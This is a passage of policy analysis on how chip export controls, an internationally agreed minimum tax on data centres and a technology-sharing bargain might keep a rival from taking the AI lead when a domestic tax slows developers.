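Export controls on chips could make it harder for a rival to take the lead when a tax slows domestic developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and say that American controls have limited its access to the most advanced ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Both claims can be true, since a rival short of chips can still copy methods. A shortage might also lead the rival to use less of its computing power for safety, which would increase the harm if it did take the lead.

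Export controls on chips could discourage relocation too. Operators abroad need the same chips, so the US government could license exports only to data centres whose owners accept an equivalent charge. It could not tax the exports themselves, because the US Constitution forbids it. Host governments might also object to collecting a tax that the US designed.

A minimum price agreed between countries would deal with both relocation and the loss of the lead. If a foreign government also taxed its developers, cutting the harm from a foreign lead from 15 to 12, and the chance of a domestic lead stayed at 70 per cent, expected harm would fall from 11.5 to 9.2. The domestic tax alone raised it to 11.85. A country could still charge more than the minimum, and its developers would save only the difference by leaving.

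Only a few countries would have to agree at first, because the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power in 2025 and China had 14 per cent. Data centres are also easier to count than most things governments tax, because they are large and depend on a few chip suppliers. But a government could collect the agreed tax and quietly return it as cheap land or power. American states already give a typical data centre incentives worth $338 million, about two-thirds of what the 3 per cent tax on receipts would cost it. The agreement would therefore have to cover subsidies as well as taxes.

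Each country would also prefer that other countries' developers pay the tax while its own do not. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a global minimum tax on company profits, which addresses this problem by letting other countries collect the difference when one charges too little. The United States later obtained an exemption for American multinationals from the tax's main rules, which shows how hard it is to hold a large country to such a deal.

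A leader could instead offer a rival some of its technology in exchange for leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues describe Stafford and Trager's model of such a bargain, which was inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader gains from the bargain only if it is far enough ahead of the rival, and American and Chinese developers may already be too close in ability.
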